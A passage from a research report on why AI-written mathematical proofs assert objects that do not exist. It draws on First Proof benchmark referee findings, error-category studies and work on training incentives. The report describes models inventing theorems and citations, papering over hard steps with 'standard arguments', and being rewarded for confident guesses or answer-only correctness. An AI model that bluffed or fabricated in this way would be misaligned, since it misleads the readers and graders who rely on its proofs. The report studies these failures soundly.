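For larger n, Nelson looked for the first place where the proof claims more about the support of V than is true in general. He found it in what the proof called the "standard Howe-vector existence result". The support condition in this supposedly standard result never holds. Multiplying a matrix g by a nonzero number z multiplies V(g) by the central character of V at z, which is never zero. Therefore, if V is nonzero at g, it is nonzero at every nonzero multiple of g, and no V can satisfy a support condition that includes some of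 those multiples and excludes others.

This case is like the 3-regular graph on 7 vertices. The proof doesn't list a central character among its requirements for V, but V has one because it belongs to π.

In his own proof, Nelson gives an explicit witness V, a shifted copy of the newvector of π, which is a function that earlier theorems single out by its symmetry. He then computes the integral exactly using a known functional equation. In the example above, his formula gives a number of absolute value √5/4, which matches the table once the four products are averaged instead of added.

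### False statements about objects that exist

In Question 1, Martin Hairer asks whether the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to its shift by a smooth function that isn't identically zero. This measure comes from quantum field theory and describes very rough random functions in three dimensions. Two measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to exactly the same sets. For example, a bell curve is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself, but the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is not equivalent to its shift by 1/2, since only the shifted one gives any probability to the numbers between 1 and 1.5.

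In some runs, the model started from the false premise that Φ⁴₃ is equivalent to the free field measure, a simpler Gaussian measure. The premise is believable because it holds in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the two measures are mutually singular, meaning that some set has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. The model's deduction from the premise was valid. The free field measure is equivalent to its own smooth shifts, so Φ⁴₃ would be too if the premise were true. The model therefore answered yes, but the correct answer is no.

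Hairer and his co-author Jacopo Peroni proved that the shifted and unshifted measures are mutually singular too, by constructing a set that separates them. Roughly, they smooth a random function at a scale set by N, cube it, correct the cube for its infinities, and divide by a power of log N. As N grows, the result tends to zero for almost every function drawn from Φ⁴₃. Shifting the function adds a term that grows without bound.

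The model's error seems more naturally described as a false statement about an object that exists than as a hallucinated object. The Φ⁴₃ measure exists, but the proof wrongly claims that it is equivalent to the free field. This distinction affects how the proof can be repaired. In Question 2 a different V saves the theorem, but here there is only one measure, and correcting the statement about it removes the whole argument.

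Hairer's solution also uses a non-existent object responsibly. He sketches a tempting argument that treats Φ⁴₃ as having a density with respect to "Lebesgue measure" on an infinite-dimensional space, and notes that this measure does not exist. The sketch points to the correct answer, but he gives two reasons why it is not a proof, one of which is that another expression in it does not define a random object. He then proves the result in a different way.

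In Question 7, Shmuel Weinberger asks whether certain groups containing an element of order 2 can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold without boundary whose universal cover has no holes detectable with rational coefficients. The universal cover is the space obtained by unrolling the manifold, which gives a line for a circle and a plane for the surface of a doughnut. The fundamental group acts on this cover, and no element except the identity fixes any point.

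The AI proofs relied on a theorem about the Lefschetz number, which measures how a map acts on the holes of a space. If a map from a well-behaved compact space to itself has no fixed points, its Lefschetz number is zero. The version in the AI proofs also covered noncompact spaces, and Weinberger refuted it with a translation of the real line. The translation has no fixed points, but its Lefschetz number, as the proofs define it, is −1.

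For the translation that sends x to x + 1, the false theorem would imply that some number x satisfies x = x + 1. It would also imply that the circle cannot exist, because the circle's universal cover is the line and its fundamental group acts on the line by translations. The theorem is too general, and it produces hallucinated objects wherever someone applies it outside the cases where it holds.

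Some of the AI proofs instead used the rule that a double cover of a space has twice that space's Euler characteristic. Weinberger constructed an infinite space that is a double cover of one of its quotients, yet both have rational Euler characteristic 1. Under the rule, the double cover would have Euler characteristic 2.

He also had a more general objection, which does not depend on finding a wrong line. The proofs used only the facts that the supposed manifold is built from finitely many pieces and that it satisfies Poincaré duality, a symmetry between holes of complementary dimensions. Fowler constructed spaces that have both properties over the rational numbers and have fundamental groups of the kind in question. Any argument that used only those two properties would also prove that Fowler's spaces do not exist, so it must contain an error.

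The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose someone claims to prove that 15 is not a square using only the fact that 15 is odd. Since 9 is odd and is a square, we know without reading the proof that it is wrong, even though its conclusion is true. Likewise, Fowler's spaces are not shown to be manifolds, so they refute the proofs without answering Weinberger's question.

Nikhil Srivastava made a similar objection to an answer to his Question 4, which concerns an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, but the model's proof never used the fact that the operation involved preserves real roots. The classical argument that the model was imitating also requires two random variables to share a joint probability space, and Srivastava describes finding a substitute for that space as the main difficulty. The model did not supply one.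 According to him, it collected some facts about a random matrix, made a false claim about residues, and then asserted that the rest would follow from residue calculus.

### What the referees found in the second batch

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the second-batch tests themselves between 28 May and 1 June 2026 (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Four systems had one attempt at each of ten new problems, all with human proofs of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, called with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and combine or check its output. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had produced it.

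An answer passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. The editors told referees to consider a mathematical gap minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it and that nobody would need to review the correction. By this standard, an unproved existence claim is minor if a reader can settle it by naming an obvious witness, but not if settling it needs a new idea.

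| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 answers instead of 40. The Momus team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted its run, so the system's row probably understates what it can do.

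For two of the problems, a single example or counterexample was enough to settle the question. Problem 1 asks whether a structure can have two properties that are in tension: every automorphism (a rearrangement that preserves the structure) is computable in a certain sense, but no finite set of elements is enough to define them all in a simple way. Problem 7 asks whether every space in a certain family is contractible. The systems passed on seven of the eight attempts at these problems by producing an object and verifying it. In one answer to Problem 7, the referees especially liked how ProofCouncil recognised its counterexample as a sphere. On the other eight problems, the systems passed on only ten of 31 attempts.

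This suggests that the systems can find and check a witness when one object settles the question. The evidence is weak because the problems also differ in difficulty. The mathematicians behind Problem 7 spent a few hours trying to prove the statement, then found their own counterexample almost as soon as they started looking for one.

None of the editors' summaries describes an error as clear-cut as the disjoint neighbourhoods error in Question 8. In the nearest cases, the answer cited a source for an object's existence or properties, but the source did not support the claim.

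ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 contains an unverified conjunction, and it is unknown whether the conjunction holds. A matroid is an abstract version of the pattern of linear dependence among vectors, a valuated matroid attaches numbers to that pattern, and a flag is a sequence of valuated matroids that fit inside one another. ProofCouncil asserted that an equation it wrote down describes a flag, and cited two works. One proves the assertion only in a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the assertion is probably true, so it would be wrong on this evidence to call the flag hallucinated. But after spending a lot of time on it, they had only some ideas for a proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected the answer.

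Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote Problem 8, had predicted trouble at about this point. Before the test, they registered estimates that a good AI system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right map and a 40–50% chance of clearly verifying that it sends points where it should, and none of the four systems passed.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 2 cites the wrong construction for an object that does exist. The problem concerns paper Möbius bands, which are strips of paper joined at the ends with a twist. One part of the answer needs an example of a band bent into space smoothly and without stretching. ChatGPT credited this example to Michael Sadowsky, but his construction is only C¹, meaning that its first derivatives are continuous while higher ones need not exist. Halpern and Weaver gave the first smooth example in 1977. Replacing the reference repairs the step, and the answer passed with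 minor revisions.

Problem 5 asks for a proof or disproof that a random process evolving over time has at most one invariant probability measure, which is a distribution that the process leaves unchanged. ChatGPT's answer cited a theorem about absolute continuity. A distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to a measure μ if it gives probability zero to every set to which μ gives zero. The theorem applies to almost every starting point, meaning all except a set to which μ gives probability zero. ChatGPT dropped the word "almost" and applied the theorem to every starting point, which invalidated its answer.

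The exception can allow a second invariant measure, as in a process with two states, A and B, that never moves. Let μ give probability 1 to A. The process's later distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to μ if it starts at A, but not if it starts at B. The "almost every" statement is still true, because B has μ-probability zero. But the measure that gives probability 1 to B is also invariant.

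ChatGPT had described absolute continuity at every point as the key point of the proof, and the editors remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by proving a result of the required kind with a careful estimate, and its referees rated that answer essentially flawless. So ChatGPT's assertion may well be true, as with the nonzero integral in Question 2, but its proof lacked the estimate, which was the hard part.

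Other answers failed because the system had invented a theorem or a definition. For Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem nearly identical to the statement it had to prove, attributing it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 10, Momus made up a definition of "proper proximality", the property at issue, and cited a paper that predates the definition for the general class of algebras in the problem. A reader can catch both errors by opening the cited paper, without following the rest of the proof. A reader who checks the papers for ProofCouncil's flag learns only that the claim lacks support, not whether the flag exists.

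### Careful routine steps around a missing hard one

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the referees often commented that the systems wrote out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps. The systems sometimes justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that do not contain the claim.

The referees found ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 generally lucid and readable. However, it spends a long time on easy material and covers the most important step in a single vague paragraph, citing well-known works that are irrelevant to the claim. In its answer to Problem 10, ChatGPT cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. One referee commented that the approach does work, but that this is neither obvious nor routine.

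The answers sometimes explained even trivial steps. In a correct answer to Problem 9, the UCLA harness explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. On Problem 6, Momus set out definitions, split the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where Momus completed the proof with an unjustified claim. On Problem 1, Momus argued for a false conclusion and spent most of its answer verifying an added hypothesis that it did not need.

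This pattern also occurs in the first batch. Both answers to Question 8 had the linear algebra near a vertex right but the gluing wrong. In Question 2, ChatGPT handled the choice of W and the reduction correctly but went wrong on the existence of V, which was the point of the problem. Daniel Spielman reports that Gemini's answer to his Question 6 made some correct statements and then explained only vaguely how the proof could end.

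An unverified conjunction fits easily into such a proof because it takes up little space. The three words "choose disjoint neighbourhoods" replaced the whole problem of making the smoothings compatible. So a large amount of correct detail elsewhere is poor evidence that the object exists. A referee who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to that point and check how much of the answer addresses it, as Abouzaid did. Other readers are more likely to spend time on the long computations, which are usually correct.

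The pattern is the referees' impression of these 39 answers, and nobody measured it. Human authors also write "by standard arguments". If there is a difference, it may be that a human expert who leaves out a step has usually judged it easy, and readers rely on that judgment.

### Results of the third batch

Newer systems did better. According to First Proof's press release of 14 October 2026, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers, and at least one system solved each problem. The human proofs were up to 12 pages long, compared with eight in the second batch, so the improvement does not seem to come from problems with shorter proofs.

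The release describes each score as two higher than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this does not match the June report, which shows six passes and no answer to Problem 6. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* had reported the best system's result in that batch as "six or seven".

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists three other systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, a harness that also uses GPT-6 Astra, answered four problems correctly. Humanize uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, and all of its answers contained major errors. The reviewers judged it generally less capable than ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced several of the failed proofs above.

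The organisers also changed the scoring so that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a system could score higher by giving no answer than by giving a wrong one. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the problems and answered three of the other five correctly. Under the earlier rules, a system lost nothing by covering a gap with a confident existence claim, though some disclosed their gaps anyway. In the first batch, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro responded that it could not answer Question 6 and gave a correct partial result.

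First Proof reports that citations also improved substantially, but the reviewers found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's.

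## How often such errors occur in AI-written proofs

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI-written proofs contain hallucinated objects. Several studies count errors in such proofs, and one tests whether models can produce objects with listed properties, but none reports unsupported existence claims as a separate category. To count these claims, a grader would have to find every existence claim in a proof, decide whether the proof depends on it, and look for an argument supporting it. Counting hallucinated objects would also require proving in each case that no suitable object exists, which can be harder than the original problem.

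The existing figures therefore limit the answer only loosely. Most of them also come from models that their developers have since replaced.

### Asking for the object itself

The most direct test is to ask a model for an object with several properties and let a program check the answer. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MATHCONSTRUCT*, did this with 126 problems. They read about 3,500 problems from 20 mathematics competitions and looked for ones where finding the object is most of the work and checking it is easy. One problem asks for an n × n matrix that meets three conditions:

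1. Every entry on the main diagonal is 0.
2. Every other entry is positive.
3. The rank is 3. (A matrix has rank at most 3 if it is a sum of three matrices whose entries have the form aᵢbⱼ.)

The checking program accepts any rank up to 3. On that reading, it is easy to meet any two of the conditions when n = 10:

- The matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else meets the first two, but its rank is 10.
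- The matrix with 1 in every position meets the last two, but its diagonal is wrong.
- The matrix with 0 in every position meets the first and third, but it has no positive entries.

These conditions can all hold at once, unlike "even", "prime" and "greater than 2". An example is the matrix with (i − j)² in row i and column j. Its entries are 0 when i = j and positive otherwise, and since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², it is a sum of three matrices of the required form.

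The same formula works for every n from 3 upwards. (At n = 2 the wording describes an object that doesn't exist, because a 2 × 2 matrix has rank at most 2. The program would still accept an answer, and Balunović and colleagues generally left out such tiny cases.) To see whether a model had found a general method, they changed the numbers in the problems, which gave 475 versions, and counted how often a model solved every version of a problem. They tested 14 models from 2024 and early 2025, including these five:

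| Model | Average accuracy | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| o1 | 41.3% | 23.0% |
| Gemini Flash-Thinking | 27.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Slips in long answers may explain part of the gap between the columns, since Flash-Thinking's accuracy fell as the required objects got larger. In a separate test, most models roughly doubled their accuracy when they could run Python code.

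It would be useful to know how many wrong answers met all the conditions but one. For the matrix problem, the program checks the size, the diagonal, the other entries and the rank, in that order, and reports the first failure, so a matrix rejected for its rank passed every other check. However, Balunović and colleagues' error analysis groups wrong answers as "incorrect" whether they missed one condition or several.

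Every problem in the set has a solution, so a model that answers with a bad matrix has given a wrong example of an object that does exist. Even a full breakdown would therefore not give a rate of hallucinated objects. In 10% of its errors, QwQ, a model from Alibaba, made the opposite mistake of declaring that the object did not exist.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the second First Proof batch, in mid-2026, newer systems made eight attempts at two research problems, each of which can be settled by finding a single object, and seven of the attempts passed.

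### Error categories in graded proofs

In these problems the object is the whole answer. In a proof, a model can introduce an object as one step, so studies of whole proofs are more relevant to this error. Guo and colleagues had ten models write proofs for 200 problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each proof and marked which kinds of error it contained. The best model, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 59.5% of the proofs right, while o1 got 14%.

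The judge chose from ten categories, plus one for anything else. Guo and colleagues report that the models had similar error profiles, in which four categories dominated.

| Category | What it covers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Logic violation | A step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra | High |
| Hidden assumption | A theorem or operation used without establishing its conditions | High |
| Vague argument | Intuition, a picture or the word "obvious" in place of a reason | High |
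| Incomplete proof | An essential part is missing | High |
| Invalid construction | An object that cannot exist or lacks a required property | Low |
| Transformation error | A weaker or non-equivalent statement in place of the original | Low |
| Over-generalization | A general conclusion from a few cases | Low |
| Wrong division | Cases that overlap or leave something out | Low |
| Circular reasoning | The conclusion serves as a premise | Low |
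| Boundary neglect | No check of endpoints or extreme cases | Low |

The category "invalid construction" is the closest match to the errors this report covers. One of its examples is a function that is "everywhere linear yet nowhere differentiable". Some functions are linear, such as f(x) = x, and others are nowhere differentiable, such as the continuous function Weierstrass described. No function can be both, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere and so has a derivative at every point.

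Hallucinated objects could be common despite the low frequency of this category. The category also includes wrong witnesses, which raises the count, but a judge puts an object there only after noticing that something is wrong with it. The linear function is easy to catch because two of its properties directly contradict each other. If the judge notices only that the proof gives no reason for the object to exist, three of the four most common categories fit at least as well: "hidden assumption", "vague argument" and "incomplete proof". An unknown share of the errors in those categories could therefore be unverified conjunctions.

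The judge may also be unreliable. Guo and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on a sample of 240 proofs and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.88), but they compared only whether a proof was correct, not which errors it contained. Different judges also accepted very different shares of o3's proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 32.5%, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 46.5%, and Doubao 1.6 accepted 63.5%. Judges that disagree this much about whether a proof has any error probably don't agree well on the type of error.

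For *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians contributed research-level problems and graded the answers to their own problems without knowing which model had written them. The latest version has 77 problems and includes models from 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 49% of the problems completely, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 46%, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 32%.

Graders could mark four kinds of error: faulty logic, hallucination, miscalculation and misunderstanding of a concept. They found logical errors in 40% of Opus 4.6's responses, and each of the other kinds in well under 20%. Schmitt and colleagues say the logical errors often consist of unfounded assumptions or false implications. Unsupported existence claims are unfounded assumptions, but the share of the 40% that they account for is unknown. They could also appear in more than 40% of responses, since a grader might record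 a non-existent object as a hallucination or a misunderstanding instead. When several people graded the same answers in a small test, they agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time, but less consistently on the kinds of error.

The graders' comments are more informative here than the percentages. Schmitt and colleagues report that in a flawed proof, the model often makes the problem much easier with just one false claim or simplifying assumption, which it presents as a "well-known result". This description fits an unverified conjunction and an invented theorem equally well. Different models sometimes took the same shortcut independently, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that the claim is true.

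### Unsupported claims in eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee looked for this kind of claim specifically. They started from the contributors' comments on the first First Proof batch and sorted the failures into four modes:

1. **Citation fabrication:** the model invents a paper, a lemma or an attribution.
2. **Premise smuggling:** the model states a non-trivial claim as background knowledge, with no proof or citation.
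3. **Silent reformulation:** the model solves an easier problem and presents it as the original one.
4. **Local-to-global gap:** each local step is correct, but nothing shows that the pieces fit together.

Hallucinated objects are not a separate error mode. The function that ChatGPT needed in Question 2 counts as citation fabrication, because the proof attributed its existence to a "standard Howe-vector existence result". The failed gluing in Question 8, where one answer required disjoint neighbourhoods that cannot exist, counts as a local-to-global gap. Counting errors by mode would not show that these two have anything in common.

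Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt Questions 1, 2 and 5, and examined eight of the resulting proofs. None of the eight was correct, and each contained at least one unsupported load-bearing claim. The claims differ in type, as the table shows. (Question 5 is from algebraic topology and asks for the definition of a filtration, a way of breaking an object into layers, along with a proof about it.)

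| Proof | Unsupported claim | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, run 1 | The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field | False statement about an object that exists |
| Question 1, run 2 | The free field, its square and its cube all give well-defined random variables | One of the three objects does not exist |
| Question 1, run 3 | A rule for expanding powers of a shifted field still holds in three dimensions | Invalid formula |
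| Question 2, run 1 | A known theorem about an integral applies despite an added twist | Theorem outside its conditions |
| Question 2, run 2 | No choice of functions cancels a certain denominator | Denial that an existing object exists |
| Question 5, runs 1 and 3 | Results about ordinary filtrations carry over to a new kind | Theorem outside its conditions |
| Question 5, run 2 | A result "follows directly from the definition" | Missing argument |

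The types in the last column are not Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's own. Their objection to the second run on Question 1 is that it skips over how certain correction terms change when the field shifts. But the claim also fails earlier, because the cube does not exist as a random object of the required kind. At two points a small distance r apart, the correlation between the free field's values grows like 1/r. For the square and the cube, after the usual subtraction of infinities, it grows like 1/r² and 1/r³. The variance of an average over a region then involves the integral of the correlation times r², since a sphere of radius r has an area proportional to r². Near r = 0 this gives

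- for the square, ∫ (1/r²) · r² dr = ∫ dr, which is finite;
- for the cube, ∫ (1/r³) · r² dr = ∫ dr/r, which is infinite.

The model listed three random objects in one sentence and called it a standard result that all three are well defined, but only the first two are. By this count, one of the eight proofs relies on a hallucinated object. The second run on Question 2 made the reverse error by assuming that no suitable pair of functions exists, although Nelson's proof shows that one does.

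Citations were a smaller problem. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's software extracted 22, matched 16 to real papers and left six unresolved. The researchers could not find one of the six at all, but they did not confirm that any was invented. The software's matching was lenient, and it accepted a reference to a real paper that gave one author the wrong initials.

They also built a tool that searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a model whether the claim attached to the phrase is unsupported. The model correctly identified five unsupported claims, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. The tool missed the faulty claims in the other four because no such phrase appeared next to them, and it would miss an object introduced with a plain "let" for the same reason.

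Eight out of eight is not conclusive, because a true rate of 70% would produce it about 6% of the time even if the proofs were independent, and they were not, since several answer the same question. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose the three questions because the contributors had reported invented citations or unjustified premises in answers to them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker than the models in the original test.

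### A random sample of conjectures

Benchmarks and company announcements both involve selection, so it is hard to generalise from either. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints, one per paper. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all of them, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried those left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those still unresolved. Together they proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved.

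A counterexample must satisfy every hypothesis of the conjecture and violate its conclusion, so each of the 70 involves a claim that one object has all these properties. A fresh instance of the same model reviewed the 125 proposed solutions, accepting 84% and rejecting about 20. Jenne and colleagues do not classify the reasons for rejection. Even if every rejection concerned an object without the claimed properties, which is unlikely, such errors would affect 16% of the proposed solutions. The true rate could still be higher, since no expert checked the accepted solutions and the reviewer may share the solver's mistakes.

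A more visible problem than hallucinated objects was that some of the model's counterexamples were real but trivial, such as a graph with a single vertex or the group with one element. They met every condition in the conjecture as written, but the authors had probably meant to exclude them.

The instructions may also have affected the results. In IMProofBench, models almost never declined to answer. Jenne and colleagues told the models in the first pass that a proof with a gap is "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED", and GPT-5.6 Sol left 118 of the 200 conjectures open. The models and problems also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but it suggests that a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

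### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), citing Retraction Watch, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation.

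The press reports identify the three manuscripts by their error, not by title. A construction is supposed to produce an object with certain properties, so the two dependent manuscripts may have relied on an object that nobody had shown to exist. But a sign error is a calculation mistake, and a failed construction does not rule out another object with the required properties. On the available evidence, it would be wrong to count these as hallucinated objects.

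One failure led to all three withdrawals, so the number of errors depends on whether one counts manuscripts or causes. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, and the 17 withdrawn or revised ones are 2.4%, but neither figure is an error rate, because both include only problems found within a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, still lists three withdrawals. It also reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, and that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

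Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas the November report credits outside experts. This matters for the count because a company audit might have covered the whole collection, while outside readers pick the papers that interest them. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough. Readers can therefore learn little from the manuscripts about how often the model's other attempts failed, or why.

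Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. The descriptions began as AI readings of the manuscripts, and the survey does not verify the proofs. One pattern Xie identifies is "existence instead of construction", which means arguing that something exists without fully specifying it. Xie names eight examples (21% of the sample) to illustrate the pattern, but did not count every case.

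An existence proof can be valid without producing an example of the object, but it is harder to check because nobody can examine the object. Two of the examples claim to refute conjectures of Irving Kaplansky about algebraic structures built from groups. Their constructions use random choices or searches with parameters as large as e³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 130,000 digits, so no computer could write out the object and test it. Another example is about Hilbert's sixteenth problem, which concerns the number of limit cycles (isolated closed paths) in certain systems of equations. The manuscript claims that this number has a finite upper limit for each degree, but gives no way to calculate the limit.

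For five of the eight, Xie lists a Lean proof of the main result, although none was run for the survey. The other three are the claims about Hilbert's tenth problem, Hilbert's sixteenth problem and the nearby Lagrangian conjecture, a question about surfaces like those in First Proof's Question 8. A reader who doubts the existence argument in any of these three has to work through it by hand.

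## Why language models assert objects they have not checked

The studies that count errors in AI-written proofs do not separate hallucinated objects from other errors, so they can't show directly what causes these hallucinations. Most proposed explanations are about false statements in general, and not all of them explain why a model would claim that an object has several properties without checking, even though the check is often only a line or two long.

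### Training that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, looks separately at two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Developers then adjust it in post-training, often to make it more accurate.

For pretraining, they argue that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training text contains no errors. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to E. Now use the model as a classifier that accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Test the classifier on a mixture of half training text and half errors picked uniformly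 from E, and let m be the fraction it gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the probability of accepted texts in the training data and the probability the model gives them. It should be small after pretraining, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the training data.

The proof is short:

- Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction a of the errors. Each of these has probability above 1/|E|, so together they have probability at least a.
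- Suppose it rejects a fraction r of the training text. Then the model gives rejected texts a total probability of at least r − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this belongs to valid texts, since each has probability at most 1/|E|, and the rest belongs to errors.
- Adding the two amounts gives err ≥ a + r − δ − |V|/|E|, and a + r = 2m.

The paper's main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

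The inequality also holds for proofs, but it guarantees many errors only when the classifier is poor. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday, whereas adding up degrees shows that no 3-regular graph on 7 vertices exists. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar contrast, using letter counting as an example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Checking a witness one property at a time is a similar task. Some existence claims are much harder to check, and the paper lists computational difficulty as a separate source of error.

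The pretraining argument therefore seems to fit invented citations better than hallucinated objects, because mathematics doesn't determine which theorem a paper lists as Proposition 9.1. That numbering is arbitrary, like a person's birthday.

The argument about post-training concerns how developers test their models. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model with any chance of being right does best by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading, including two collections of mathematics problems. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer is right with probability q can then expect

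q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive exactly when q > t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

This carries over to proofs more easily. Suppose a proof is complete except for one existence claim that the model can't prove. Asserting the claim may still earn credit, because it may be true or the grader may miss the gap, whereas admitting the gap earns nothing from a strict grader. But the same grading also rewards checking the claim if the check leads to a correct proof. So the incentive to bluff best explains claims that are hard to settle, such as ProofCouncil's unproved flag in First Proof's second batch. It explains less well why a model would choose disjoint neighbourhoods of the edges and vertices of a surface, which a quick check would have ruled out.

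### Rewards that depend on the conclusion

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a faulty step doesn't lower it if the answer is still correct. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren 2026), a draft about using language models for economic theory, cites research in which models got credit for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

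Scoring a proof only by its conclusion could reward a hallucinated object. In the simplest case of First Proof's Question 2, a program that scored this way would have given ChatGPT's proof full marks, although the proof relies on a function that does not exist.

A grader that reads the whole proof may not be much stricter. *QEDBENCH* quotes an evaluation in which GPT-5.2 Pro gave an answer a quarter of the marks for being a coherent proof, even though it was about a different area of mathematics. A model trained against such a grader could learn that a coherent proof earns marks whether or not the objects in it exist.

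Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, tested the effect of rewarding a model for recognising false statements. They took 3,026 true statements from research papers, generated a subtly false version of each, and trained a small DeepSeek model to judge them. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict of "true" or "false" and 0 otherwise. They then tested the model on 200 true and 200 false statements from later papers.

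| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Called a false statement false | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| Called a true statement false | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| Gave no usable verdict | 38.0% | 0.25% |

Before training, the model's verdicts contained essentially no information about which statements were true. Afterwards they contained some, but the model also rejected about half of the true statements. Cheng and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain in accuracy to the model finishing with a verdict at all. The training reward did not depend on the reasoning, so a correct verdict earned full marks even when it was backed by a non-existent object.

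A proof assistant can provide a reward that depends on every step of a proof. Koren describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on about 80 million formal statements, with Lean checking its proofs. An attempt that leaves an existence claim unproved does not count. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result concerns formal proofs and does not show whether such training would make a model's informal proofs more careful.

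Rewarding models for their final answers explains unchecked intermediate objects more directly than the general argument about guessing does, because a final answer does not show whether a witness exists. But if these rewards were the only cause, we would expect carelessness at every intermediate step, and First Proof's referees saw meticulous routine steps and gaps at the hard ones. Routine steps may be easy to write out because the training text contains many like them, but this is a guess.

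### Going along with the request

A model may also assert that an object exists because someone asked it to. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove false statements. They began with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini used the solutions to turn the problems into false but believable statements, and an Olympiad medallist refined these and discarded the weak ones, leaving 504.

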